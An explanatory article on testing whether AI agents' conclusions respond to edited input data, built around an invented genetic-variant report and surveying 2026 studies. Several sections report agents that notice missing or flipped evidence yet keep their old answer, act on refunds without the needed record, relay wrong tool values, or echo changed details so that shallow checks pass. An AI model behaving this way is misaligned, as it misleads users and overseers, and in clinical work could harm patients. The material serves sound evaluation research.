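# Testing whether a changed input alters an AI agent's conclusions or only its wording

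## An agent that copies the new detail and keeps the old conclusion

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It writes code or calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and finally writes up an answer. Companies and researchers now give agents whole analyses, from raw data to finished report. To test whether such a report rests on the supplied data, you can change the data on purpose, run the agent again and see whether the conclusions change. This idea is older than agents. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) traces it through software testing, language processing and medical AI before applying it to agents that analyse biological data.

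An agent can copy the changed detail into its report without updating anything that depends on it. This makes the test easy to misread, because the report seems to respond to the change while its conclusion still reflects the old data.

### A genetic report with ten claims

Take an invented case. A laboratory has sequenced a patient's DNA and found a variant, a place where the patient's DNA differs from the standard human sequence, in a gene called G1. Cells use the gene to build a protein 600 building blocks long. Everyone has two copies of G1, and losing one working copy causes a disease. The agent receives the patient's test file and a reference folder, which holds the gene's sequence, a table showing how common each variant is in the general population, and the published rules for classifying variants. It writes a report of ten claims, a claim being one statement that can be true or false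 on its own:

1. The sample is S-104.
2. The variant is c.412C>T (at position 412 of the gene's coding sequence, a T stands in place of a C).
3. The variant cuts the protein short at building block 138.
4. None of the 120,400 gene copies in the population table has the variant.
5. The variant meets two criteria for disease-causing variants, PVS1 and PM2.
6. The variant is "likely pathogenic", meaning that it probably causes the disease.
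7. The laboratory should confirm the variant by a second method and look for further evidence.
8. Testing the patient's relatives for the variant is worthwhile.
9. The sequencing machine read each position of the gene 80 times on average.
10. The analysis used the reference genome GRCh38.

Claims 3 to 8 each come from a dependent step, a step of the analysis whose correct result can depend on the detail under test, here the variant. These claims form a chain in which the criteria in claim 5 follow from the protein effect and the frequency, the classification follows from the criteria, and the advice on follow-up and relatives follows from the classification. Propagation is the passing of a change along this chain, from the variant to the conclusion. Claims 9 and 10 do not depend on the variant. Claim 2 does, but it is an echo, a string the agent only has to copy from the file without any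 analysis.

### The rules behind the classification

Claims 5 and 6 follow rules that clinical laboratories use. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published these rules jointly with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015). The laboratory checks a variant against a list of coded criteria, each with a weight, and uses the combination of weights to classify the variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

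The example uses three of the guideline's criteria. PVS1 counts as very strong evidence and applies to variants expected to stop the gene from working, provided that loss of the gene's function is a known cause of the disease. Richards and colleagues advise caution when the damage is at the far end of the gene, since the cell may still make a nearly complete protein, so the invented variant cuts the protein off early, at block 138 of 600. PM2 counts as moderate evidence and applies when a variant is absent from a large sample of the general population. One very strong and one moderate criterion together give "likely pathogenic", which the guideline defines as more than 90% certainty that the variant causes disease. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

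In the other direction, a single criterion is enough. Under BA1, a variant with a frequency above 5% is benign, because a variant that common is very unlikely to cause a rare inherited disease. The 5% is a share of gene copies, and each person has two, so a variant on 5% of copies turns up in almost 10% of people (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, if copies pair at random).

The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium with US government funding, has since refined these rules. In *Updated Recommendation for the Benign Stand Alone ACMG/AMP Criterion*, Ghosh, Harrison and colleagues (2018) confirmed that a laboratory applying BA1 need not weigh any other evidence. They now require a frequency above 5% in at least one continental population, with at least 2,000 gene copies observed. They also looked for exceptions among 103 variants that passed the 5% mark but had been reported as disease-causing.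 They set 94 aside and put nine on an exception list, four as pathogenic and five as uncertain. Unlike BA1, G1 has no exceptions, by stipulation.

The revisions to the rarity criterion, PM2, come closer to undermining the example. In *Updated ACMG/AMP specifications for variant interpretation and gene curations*, ClinGen's panels for a group of developmental disorders lowered PM2 from "moderate" to "supporting" so that rarity alone would not count too heavily. Under the 2015 rules for combining criteria, PVS1 plus one supporting criterion is not enough for "likely pathogenic", so the variant would drop to "uncertain significance". But the panel for the cancer gene PALB2, in *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines*, accepts exactly that combination as "likely pathogenic". A laboratory that adopts the first change therefore keeps the original "likely pathogenic" classification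 only if it also adopts the second. A test built on this example needs a single rulebook in the folder, the same one for every run.

The example uses the 2015 rules, though a points-based successor is being developed. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the successor, and ClinGen offers a pilot calculator for the draft, marked as not intended for clinical use.

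### Three edits

An edit is a deliberate change to one part of the agent's input that leaves the task the same. Paired runs are runs of the same agent on the original input and on an edited version. Here, every edit changes only the patient's test file. The reference folder stays the same, so the agent has to look up what the change implies.

The mildest edit renames the sample from S-104 to S-377. Claim 1 should change and the other nine should not.

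Another edit replaces the variant with c.655C>T, a different rare variant that also cuts the protein short, at block 219. The population table has no copies of it among the 118,900 it covers at that position. The details of claims 2, 3 and 4 should change, but the criteria are still PVS1 and PM2, so the classification and the advice should stay the same. An agent that revised its conclusion here would be wrong, so an unchanged conclusion is not a fault in itself.

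The most important edit changes the variant to c.703G>A, which replaces amino acid 235 with a similar one rather than cutting the protein short. In one continental population, 8% of gene copies carry it, so about 15% of people there have at least one copy. At that frequency BA1 applies and the variant is benign. Following Richards and colleagues, a doctor can conclude that it is not the cause of the patient's disorder, so there is nothing to follow up and no reason to test relatives for it. Claims 2 to 8 should all change.

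Real genes contain such a mixture. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* lists variants in a single gene, including one that is benign on BA1 alone (p.Glu229Lys) and a pathogenic one that cuts the protein short (p.Glu173Ter).

### Three reports on the common variant

Suppose the agent now runs on the file with the common variant, c.703G>A. It could hand back any of these:

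| Claim | Nothing changes | Only the variant's name changes | Everything dependent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | S-104 | S-104 | S-104 |
| 2. Variant | c.412C>T | c.703G>A | c.703G>A |
| 3. Effect on protein | cut short at block 138 | cut short at block 138 | one block swapped at 235 |
| 4. Frequency | 0 of 120,400 copies | 0 of 120,400 copies | 8% of copies |
| 5. Criteria met | PVS1, PM2 | PVS1, PM2 | BA1 |
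| 6. Classification | likely pathogenic | likely pathogenic | benign |
| 7. Follow-up | confirm, seek more evidence | confirm, seek more evidence | none |
| 8. Relatives | testing worthwhile | testing worthwhile | no reason to test |
| 9. Coverage | 80 reads | 80 reads | 80 reads |
| 10. Reference genome | GRCh38 | GRCh38 | GRCh38 |

The middle column shows shallow sensitivity, where the report repeats the edited detail but does not change the steps that depend on it. Seven claims should differ from the original report, but only one does. Claims 3 to 8 in that column read smoothly because they were all correct for the old variant.

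*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) uses almost the same three outcomes. It edits cancer patients' records and compares a model's treatment recommendations before and after. The model scores 0 if nothing changes, 0.5 if it acknowledges the new fact but leaves the recommendations alone, and 1 if it updates them correctly. When an edit turns a tumour's HER2 result from positive to negative, the model must drop every drug that targets HER2 to get full marks, and a hedge in the rationale earns half. Half a point may be fair for an explicit acknowledgement, since an attentive doctor could notice it. It would be too much for an agent that merely copies c.703G>A out of a file, because that shows only that the agent opened the file.

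### Null, withdrawal and flip edits

Zhang and Li give a more formal account, which helps show where a changed input can fail to affect the answer. An agent has a task x and data E. At each step it takes an action u (some code or a tool call), and running that action on the data returns an observation, o = Exec(u, E). A model with parameters θ computes the final answer a from the task and the whole sequence of actions and observations. The data can therefore affect the answer only through the observations. But θ also carries prior knowledge from training, which can affect the answer independently of the data. With a real and well-studied gene, an agent might have learned in training that variants in it tend to be harmful, and write the usual report under whatever variant name it finds in the file.

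Now let s(E) be the answer that the data support, and let T be an edit. Zhang and Li sort edits by what they do to s:

- A null edit leaves the supported answer as it was: s(T(E)) = s(E).
- A withdrawal edit removes the evidence needed to decide the question, so that s(T(E)) is undefined.
- A flip edit makes the data support a different, known answer: s(T(E)) = c′, where c′ differs from s(E).

In the genetic example, if the answer is the classification, renaming the sample is a null edit. Switching to the other rare variant is also a null edit, even though three claims have to change, because "null" describes only the effect on the conclusion. Switching to the common variant is a flip edit. The example has no withdrawal edit, but one is easy to add by deleting the variant and leaving only the gene's name. The agent should then report that the file cannot support any classification.

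Zhang and Li applied all three kinds of edit to a question about which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a dataset from human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. For the null edit, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the donors. For the flip, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so that the data now supported PAX7. For the withdrawal, they deleted PECAM1 from the data. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, observed that PECAM1 was not in the dataset's gene list and then answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. It resembles shallow sensitivity, since in both cases the edit appears in the agent's observations, or even its prose, but doesn't change its conclusion. Across the single-cell questions, the Claude agents also kept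 the original answer in 30% of runs after a flip.

Zhang and Li argue that reading the original report carefully is no substitute for testing the agent on edited data. For any run on the original data, one can describe two agents that take the same actions and give the same answer, but would respond differently if the data changed. A judge who sees only that run has identical material for both agents and must give them the same score. On the original G1 file, for example, an agent that looks everything up and an agent that fills in a stock report could produce the same ten correct claims.

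### The reader who cannot check

A clinical geneticist would probably see within a minute that the middle report is wrong, because c.703G>A does not cut a protein short. But people often commission an analysis because they could not do it themselves. A family doctor without training in genetics can compare the sample name and the variant name with the file, and both match. Checking the six wrong claims takes a sequence, a population table or a rulebook. For this doctor, the middle report is arguably worse than the one in which nothing changes, because the unchanged report at least shows a variant name that is not in the file.

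The error can then affect medical care. Richards and colleagues warn that doctors are highly likely to act on a finding of "pathogenic", by changing a patient's treatment or monitoring, or by ending the monitoring of relatives who test negative. A finding of "likely pathogenic" calls for more supporting evidence, but it can also inform medical decisions. In the example, relatives would be tested for a harmless variant, and the search for the real cause of the patient's disease might end too early. The reverse error could do more harm. If the original file held the common variant and the new one held c.412C>T, a shallow report would give the new name but still say "benign", and would recommend no follow-up for a variant that probably causes the disease.

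## How often agents notice a change and do not act on it

The three reports on c.703G>A came from an invented case, but in 2026 several research groups ran the same kind of test on real models. They changed the data, medical records or tool results a model worked from and counted how often its conclusion changed as it should. The results varied widely. On one kind of edit to cancer patients' records, the best of six models earned 17% of the available marks. On edited abstracts of clinical trials, three models gave the right new answer 96 to 99% of the time. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in how many steps lie between the edited detail and the conclusion, and in whether the model could have guessed the original answer without the data.

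### Edited data files in cell biology

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment by Zhang and Li, which includes the question about PECAM1 and the cells that line blood vessels. They took their questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on 41 published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity cell by cell. To know how an edit should affect the answer, they needed questions that one statistic could settle from the supplied files. Only 22 qualified, and they dropped four of those because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, leaving 18.

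The study tested agents built on three scaffolds, which are software that lets a model read files and run code. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, ran Sonnet 5. Each agent attempted every version of every question three times, except Biomni, which attempted each version once. Every run started from scratch with the same prompt and no web access. Along with its answer, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and reported how far the data supported it.

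The three models in Claude Code averaged 95% on the original files. Zhang and Li then asked the same questions with no data, only a short description of the study, and the models still averaged 83%. With neither the data nor the description, they averaged 78%. The files therefore added 12 percentage points to the score with the description alone. The gain was small partly because the questions come from published papers, and a model trained on a lot of biology text can answer some of them without the files, such as what PECAM1 marks.

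After null edits, answers matched the original in 98% of pairs, the same rate as for two runs on identical files. Chance variation therefore cannot explain much of the results that follow.

After a withdrawal edit, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not support an answer. In 84% of those runs, or about 29% of all withdrawal runs, they gave the original answer anyway. They seem to have noticed the loss more often than they reported it. Their mean confidence fell from 90 to 69, their median run time rose from 30 to 49 seconds, and they still claimed full support from the data in only 16% of runs. They usually spent the extra time confirming that the gene or group of cells was missing.

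The questions had no "cannot tell" option, so an agent that admitted the data could not decide the question could still reasonably pick the likeliest answer. Zhang and Li tested this explanation by adding an option for insufficient data. The Claude agents never chose it on intact files, and chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs. Sonnet 5, for example, had found that a gene called TMPRSS2 was missing and answered partly from prior knowledge, but it abstained when given the new option on the same files. The share of original answers fell from 77% to 31%, counting partly correct answers as half. The lack of an option to abstain therefore explains much of the failure, but the agents still gave an answer in 43% of withdrawal runs when they could have abstained.

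After a flip edit, the data support a different option on the list, so an agent has less reason to keep its old answer. The Claude agents chose the newly supported option in 61% of runs and mostly kept the old answer in the rest. Distrusting the file can be reasonable. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, into the cone cells, Sonnet 5 decided that the RHO column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. A careful biologist might well do the same, and Sonnet explained what it was doing. But in most runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. When the edited data looked ordinary, as with a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed the flip in 67% of runs, only slightly more often than overall.

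The rates depend heavily on the question. On the six questions about marker genes, the Claude agents scored 96% without data and flagged a withdrawal in 24% of runs. They flagged it in 53% of runs on the four questions about which cell type is most common. Two questions have a second defensible analysis, and excluding them raises the share of flips followed from 61% to 65%. The uncertainty is large because there are only 18 questions. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of flips, with a 95% interval of 39% to 80%.

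### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the runs into one measure of how much of an agent's accuracy responds to the data. Let E be the original files, W the files with the evidence withdrawn and F the flipped files. Write a(E) for the agent's answer on E, and likewise for W and F. Let c be the correct answer on E and c′ the correct answer on F. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases that meet all of these conditions:

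- a(E) = c
- a(W) ≠ a(E), or the agent flags that W cannot support an answer
- a(F) = c′

An agent may know the answer beforehand and still pass, provided that it also responds to both edits. The Claude agents averaged 41%, and each of the six agents lost more than a third of its ordinary accuracy:

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flagged a withdrawal | Followed a flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
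|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, Sonnet 5 | 100% | not run | 28% | 67% | 39% |

Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models and the least accurate, scores highest. Part of its lead is an artefact of the measure, which counts any changed answer as a response to withdrawal. An agent that switches from one unsupported option to another gets the same credit as one that reports the gap. Under a stricter version that requires the agent to flag the gap, all six agents fall to between 17% and 28%.

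The same runs also sort the correct answers by the route that the agent seems to have taken:

| | Follows the flip | Keeps the original answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds to withdrawal** | derived | responds to withdrawal only |
| **Does not respond to withdrawal** | eliminated | recalled |

Only the derived answers count towards evidence-grounded accuracy. A withdrawal removes the evidence for the right option but leaves the evidence against the others, so an agent can still reach the original answer by elimination. The same agent can still follow a flip, because a flip gives it evidence for a different option. An answer that stays the same after both edits is what one would expect if the agent were relying on memory. A few runs fit none of the four cells because the agent responded to the flip with a third option or no answer.

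Fewer than half of the Claude agents' correct answers counted as derived. About one in five fitted the elimination pattern, and a similar share fitted the recall pattern. These names describe whether and how the answers changed across edits, and Zhang and Li did not observe an agent recalling anything.

### The PECAM1 question, run by run

The endothelial-cell question makes the arithmetic concrete. Five agents with three runs each, plus one run of Biomni, make 16 runs. All 16 answered PECAM1 on the original file and again after the null edit, so accuracy and stability were both perfect. They differed only in how they met the withdrawal and the flip:

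| Agent | Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, flagged | PAX7 | derived |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | eliminated |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |

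That gives 3 derived answers, 2 eliminated and 11 recalled. Accuracy is 16 out of 16, and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or 19%.

Every run, including the three that count as derived, answered PECAM1 on a file that no longer contained it. Haiku received credit because it also flagged the problem. The chosen option alone would not distinguish Haiku from Opus on that file. The question is also easy to answer by elimination, because the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types and a model can rule them out without opening any files.

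### Tasks with little to remember

If agents keep the old answer because they remember the biology, they should follow the data better when they have nothing to remember, and they seem to. For instance, when Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the questions, the share of flips that the Claude agents followed rose from 58% to 93%.

Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a statistical genetics benchmark built on synthetic data, so no paper contains the answers. In these problems, an edit changes the correct result by a known rule. One problem is to estimate how much the strength of a DNA loop differs between patients and controls, and swapping the two groups should reverse the sign. The true difference was 2.40. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it, so its estimate was wrong both times but changed correctly. Across all four problems, the Claude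 agents' answers changed in step with the data 53% of the time. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents seem to be limited here more by imprecision than by a failure to respond to the edits.

On these problems, the agents usually flagged missing patient files, but they never flagged the change when Zhang and Li scrambled the genetic data or the measured traits. Instead, they fitted a model and reported roughly no effect. This is partly understandable, because scrambled data looks much like data in which there is no real effect.

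In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) describe a similar result for agents that design their own experiments. They built 52 tasks from the records of real laboratories, with a second agent that simulates the laboratory and returns readings. Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model solved none of the tasks when they had no budget for experiments, so memory was of little use. Under those conditions, the agents' conclusions followed the true state of the simulated laboratory, even when Wan and Zhu changed that state and left the written handover notes unchanged. Although the agents followed the readings, they were not good at the work, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100.

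### Edited cancer records

Medical records are closer to the G1 report, because the model has to carry a changed fact through to advice. In May 2026 Turk tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 224 cases from tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The records are long, with a median of about 80,000 characters. Each model recommended treatment for the original and the edited record, and another model scored the pair 0, 0.5 or 1. Mean scores depended strongly on the type of edit:

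| Edit | Scored pairs | Lowest mean score | Highest mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a treatment that failed | 269 | 0.582 (gpt-5.4) | 0.868 (grok-4.20) |
| Reverse a biomarker result | 129 | 0.326 (gpt-5.4) | 0.523 (claude-opus-4-7) |
| Delete biomarker results | 80 | 0.225 (grok-4.20) | 0.406 (gpt-5) |
| Add or remove past surgery | 306 | 0.039 (gpt-5.4) | 0.172 (grok-4.20) |
| All edits | 789 | 0.309 (gpt-5.4) | 0.473 (grok-4.20) |

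The total includes five pairs with a changed cancer stage, too few to say anything about.

Models did best when the edit came close to stating the conclusion. If the record now includes a statement that the cancer grew despite a certain drug, it takes little further reasoning to suggest trying something else. Edits about surgery require more reasoning. If the patient never had the operation, treatment planned as a follow-up to it has to become the main treatment, and the timing of the whole plan changes. All six models did badly at this, although many of the surgery edits also produced records that made no medical sense, so model error does not account for every lost mark.

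Half marks made up between 13% and 24% of each model's scores, but they can't be read as a count of shallow sensitivity because the rule for giving them differs from edit to edit. When a HER2 result turns negative, a model gets a half mark either for hedging in its rationale or for dropping some of the HER2 drugs and keeping others. In the second case, the model has partly changed its recommendations. When the edit removes past surgery, a model gets a half mark only if it acknowledges the change but leaves its recommendations the same.

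The scoring model also could not count echoes, because it received only the tested models' treatment recommendations and not the case summaries they wrote first. A model that copied the new HER2 result into its summary and then ignored it would get 0, the same as a model that missed the edit. The half marks therefore include some partial updates that are not echoes, and miss some echoes. The half marks are also the least reliable scores. Three medical professionals rescored 100 of the pairs, and their majority score matched the scoring model's on 69. Most of the disagreements were between 0 and 0.5.

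Turk also compared these scores with a conventional measure, which rewards a model for recommending what the specialists recommended. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.49), and Grok-4.20 came last on agreement with the specialists but first on responding to edits. With only six models, this is weak evidence, because random rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 36% of the time (p = 0.36). Zhang and Li's agents show a similar reversal between accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy, which is also not statistically significant. These results are too weak to conclude that more accurate models respond less to evidence.

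### The same chart, read through a tool

The models may have missed the edited sentence among 80,000 characters. Turk's follow-up test, which used 100 of the surgery pairs, is relevant here. It gave the model no record at the start, only a tool for reading the chart one section at a time. All six models called the tool seven or eight times per case and opened the procedures section, which lists the surgery, at similar rates.

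Five models improved, by between 2.5 and 20.3 percentage points. Claude-sonnet-4-6 improved the most, from 0.070 to 0.273. Gpt-5.4 stayed at 0.050. It seems to have read the same sections as the others without benefiting from them, which points to a problem with using the information rather than finding it. Turk calls the result only suggestive, because the new set-up also changed the prompt and how the record was divided.

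The individual scores are less encouraging than the gains in those averages. With the tool, gpt-5 went from 2 fully correct responses to 8, and from 9 half marks to 31. Grok-4.20 had 5 fully correct responses both times, so its whole improvement came from half marks. Gpt-5.4's average stayed the same, but its scores shifted from 3 full and 4 half marks to no full and 10 half marks. It is uncertain what a half mark means, but reading the chart in sections seems to have made the models much better at noticing the change and only slightly better at acting on it.

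### Missing evidence and contradicting evidence

In Turk's study, five of the six models scored lower when biomarker results disappeared than when they reversed. Zhang and Li's agents also followed reversals more often than they flagged withdrawals. An experiment on agents that take actions rather than write answers found the same difference.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents office tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first establish that the charge is a duplicate and that the refund is allowed. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and in 22 of those they also tested altering a record so that it ruled out the action. The altered record reduced the share of runs in which the agent acted by 55 to 70 percentage points, depending on the model, while the missing record reduced it by only 37 to 45.

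When the record was missing, each of the three agents still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases, even though they were free to stop, unlike in Zhang and Li's questions, which forced a choice. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent queried the tool that should have held the record. This does not prove that the agent noticed the record was missing before it acted, but it makes it unlikely that the agent simply failed to look.

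Lin and colleagues then had the person making the request tell the agent that the missing record had already been checked and was fine. The number of cases in which the agent acted fell to between 6 and 10, although one would expect the reassurance to raise it. A sentence that mentions the record may draw the agent's attention to its absence in a way that an empty search result does not. The test covered only three pairings of model and scaffold (with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM series and Qwen), so it does not show how the Claude or GPT models would behave.

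### Trial abstracts, where models followed the edit

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026, *JMIR AI*) found almost no cases in which a model noticed a change and did not act on it. Windisch gave the model the abstracts of 250 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome that the researchers had fixed in advance. The model had to reply with one word, "positive" or "negative". Windisch then reversed the sentences that reported the endpoint and left nearly everything else unchanged.

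GPT-5.2 gave the new correct answer for 99% of the reversed abstracts, Gemini 3 Flash for 98% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 96%. They had scored 96 to 97% on the originals, so the reversal had almost no effect on their accuracy. Windisch also tried adding each paper's real DOI, a permanent identifier that might lead a model to recall the true result. This lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one point each and left GPT-5.2's unchanged.

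These models are older than all those Zhang and Li tested except Haiku 4.5, so progress between generations is unlikely to be the reason. They also had some knowledge of the trials. Given only the title, they were right 79 to 88% of the time, though some titles give the result away. Given only the DOI, they were right 63 to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "positive".

A more plausible reason is that the abstract states the answer in words, so the model only has to turn a sentence about the endpoint into a label. The equivalent for G1 would be a patient file that says "this variant is benign" and a question asking whether it is. With no population table to consult and no rule to apply, there is no intermediate step at which the change could fail to reach the answer. Zhang and Li's agents had to load a file, work out which statistic would settle the question and compute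 it. Windisch similarly warns that the edits created a direct and conspicuous conflict, and that results might differ on tasks involving finer detail or several documents.

The models could reply only with the single word "positive" or "negative", so they could not repeat the new detail while keeping the old conclusion. The study therefore could not have detected shallow sensitivity. Still, it rules out the idea that models generally answer from what they learned in training, because when given a plain statement that contradicts the published result, they nearly always answer in line with the statement.

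Agents sometimes accept a changed input too readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by replacing correct values in tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. The models passed on the wrong value in 68% of cases when it came from a web search, 40% when it came from another model's summary and 36% when it came from running code. They often did so on questions they could answer correctly on their own. In some of the recorded reasoning, the agent questions the tool's output, or even gives the right value, before handing the wrong one to the user. Here too the agent notices a problem and does not act on it, but this time the mistake is to follow the changed input. Following edits at a high rate is a good sign only when the task is to report what the input supports.

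### Unused evidence in ordinary runs

These experiments all change the input. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) instead examines what agents do with evidence in unedited runs. The study covers eight kinds of scientific task, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The researchers had a model mark each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement in 626 transcripts and draw links between them. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence that it never used.

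The 68% figure means that about two transcripts in three contained the pattern, not that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. An agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three models, had the highest rate at 81%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was also higher in routine workflows (82%), where an unused result may be harmless, than in tasks that call for forming and testing hypotheses (60%).

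The models are old by the standards of late 2026, especially GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, produced the annotations. Human experts reviewed 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of its labels, which is somewhat reassuring. But it was told to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a missing link makes evidence look unused, so the true rate could well be lower than 68%. Nobody edited the inputs, so nobody knows which unused results should have changed a conclusion.

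Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, looking for evidence in the transcripts that contradicted the error before the run ended. They found such evidence in 68 runs, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In 19 of the 60, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, and in the other 41 no agent mentioned it. A Claude model did the annotation. The sample cannot give an overall rate because it excludes runs that agents rescued by acting on the evidence.

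## Why a check for visible change gives false assurance

The researchers in those experiments detected the failures because they knew the right conclusion after each edit. Most checks on an agent's work have no known right conclusion to compare against. A reviewer reads the transcript, a script compares the new report with the old one, or a second model grades the answer. The shallow report on c.703G>A, which changed the variant name but kept the old "likely pathogenic" classification, can pass all of these checks.

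### Reading one run

Zhang and Li argue that if an agent ran only on the original data, even reading everything it did cannot settle whether a changed input would alter its conclusions or only its wording. Their example is a pair of agents that differ only on edited data.

To prove this formally, suppose two agents, π and π̃, both produce the same run on data E, where the run can be any trajectory τ (the actions and the observations they returned) and answer a. On the flipped data T(E), π switches to the newly supported answer and π̃ keeps the old one. An evaluator who has only the original run computes some score M(τ, a, c), where c is the correct answer on E. All three inputs are the same for both agents, so the score is the same too.

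This proves only that such pairs of agents are possible, not how common the unresponsive kind is. Since π and π̃ see the data only through their observations, they can diverge only if the edit alters something they read. A single transcript can therefore show that an agent did not use the data. If the G1 agent never opened the population table, its "0 of 120,400 copies" cannot have come from the table. But an agent might open the table, print the right row and then write the frequency it would have written anyway, and its transcript could look the same as that of an agent that used the row. On the PECAM1 question, Zhang and Li describe Opus 5.5's work on the original file as that of "a careful analyst", yet Opus kept PECAM1 in all three runs where the data pointed to PAX7.

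### Checking whether the text changed

The tester therefore has to edit the file and run the agent again. The simplest checks are whether the report changed and whether it mentions the new detail. A report that only echoes the new detail passes both, because the agent can repeat it without using the gene sequence, the population table or the classification rules. Checking for any change is the weaker test, because agents write each report afresh and two reports on the same file will usually differ somewhere.

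Researchers who study models' explanations of their own answers encountered this problem earlier. In their Counterfactual Test, they insert text into the input and, if the model's prediction changes, check whether its explanation includes the inserted text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that a model can trivially get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

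*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a version of this test that makes a further gap easy to see. For each of N paired runs, let Δ be 1 if the answer changed and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 if not. The score is

1 − (1/N) Σ Δ(1 − m)

A pair lowers the score only if the answer changed and the explanation left out the edit. A case of shallow sensitivity meets neither condition, because the answer stays the same (Δ = 0) and the text mentions the edit (m = 1). The score is also high whenever answers rarely change. Suppose the answer changes in 10 of 100 pairs and the explanation mentions the edit in 5 of those 10. The score is 95%, even though the explanation left out the edit in half of the pairs where the answer changed. The paper therefore also reports the rate of mentions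 among changed answers alone, which here would be 50%.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) instead measures the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. A model can no longer score well by mentioning every insertion, because it has to mention those that changed the answer and leave out those that did not. This works for testing whether explanations are honest about what changed the answer, but it doesn't test whether the answer should have changed. If an agent mentions every insertion and never changes its answer, neither quantity varies and the correlation is undefined.

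### Measuring how similar two reports are

A tester might hope to do better by measuring the size of the change. Edit distance, counted in words, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Word overlap is the number of distinct words the texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. Take claim 8 of the genetic report, "Testing the patient's relatives for the variant is worthwhile", and compare it with two other sentences:

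| New sentence | Advice | Edit distance | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the patient's relatives for the variant is not worthwhile | reversed | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Family members should also have this test | the same | 9 | 0 |

Both measures rate the reversal as the smaller change. The same problem occurs with whole reports. After the edit that renames the sample, a correct report changes only in the sample name. After the switch to the common variant, the shallow report changes only in the variant name, and six of its claims are wrong. Since each report differs from its original by one string, no cut-off on the amount of change can separate them.

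Embeddings are supposed to capture a text's content rather than its wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions agree, with 1 meaning they are identical. Several software packages for building agents treat two texts as having the same meaning if their cosine similarity is above a cut-off.

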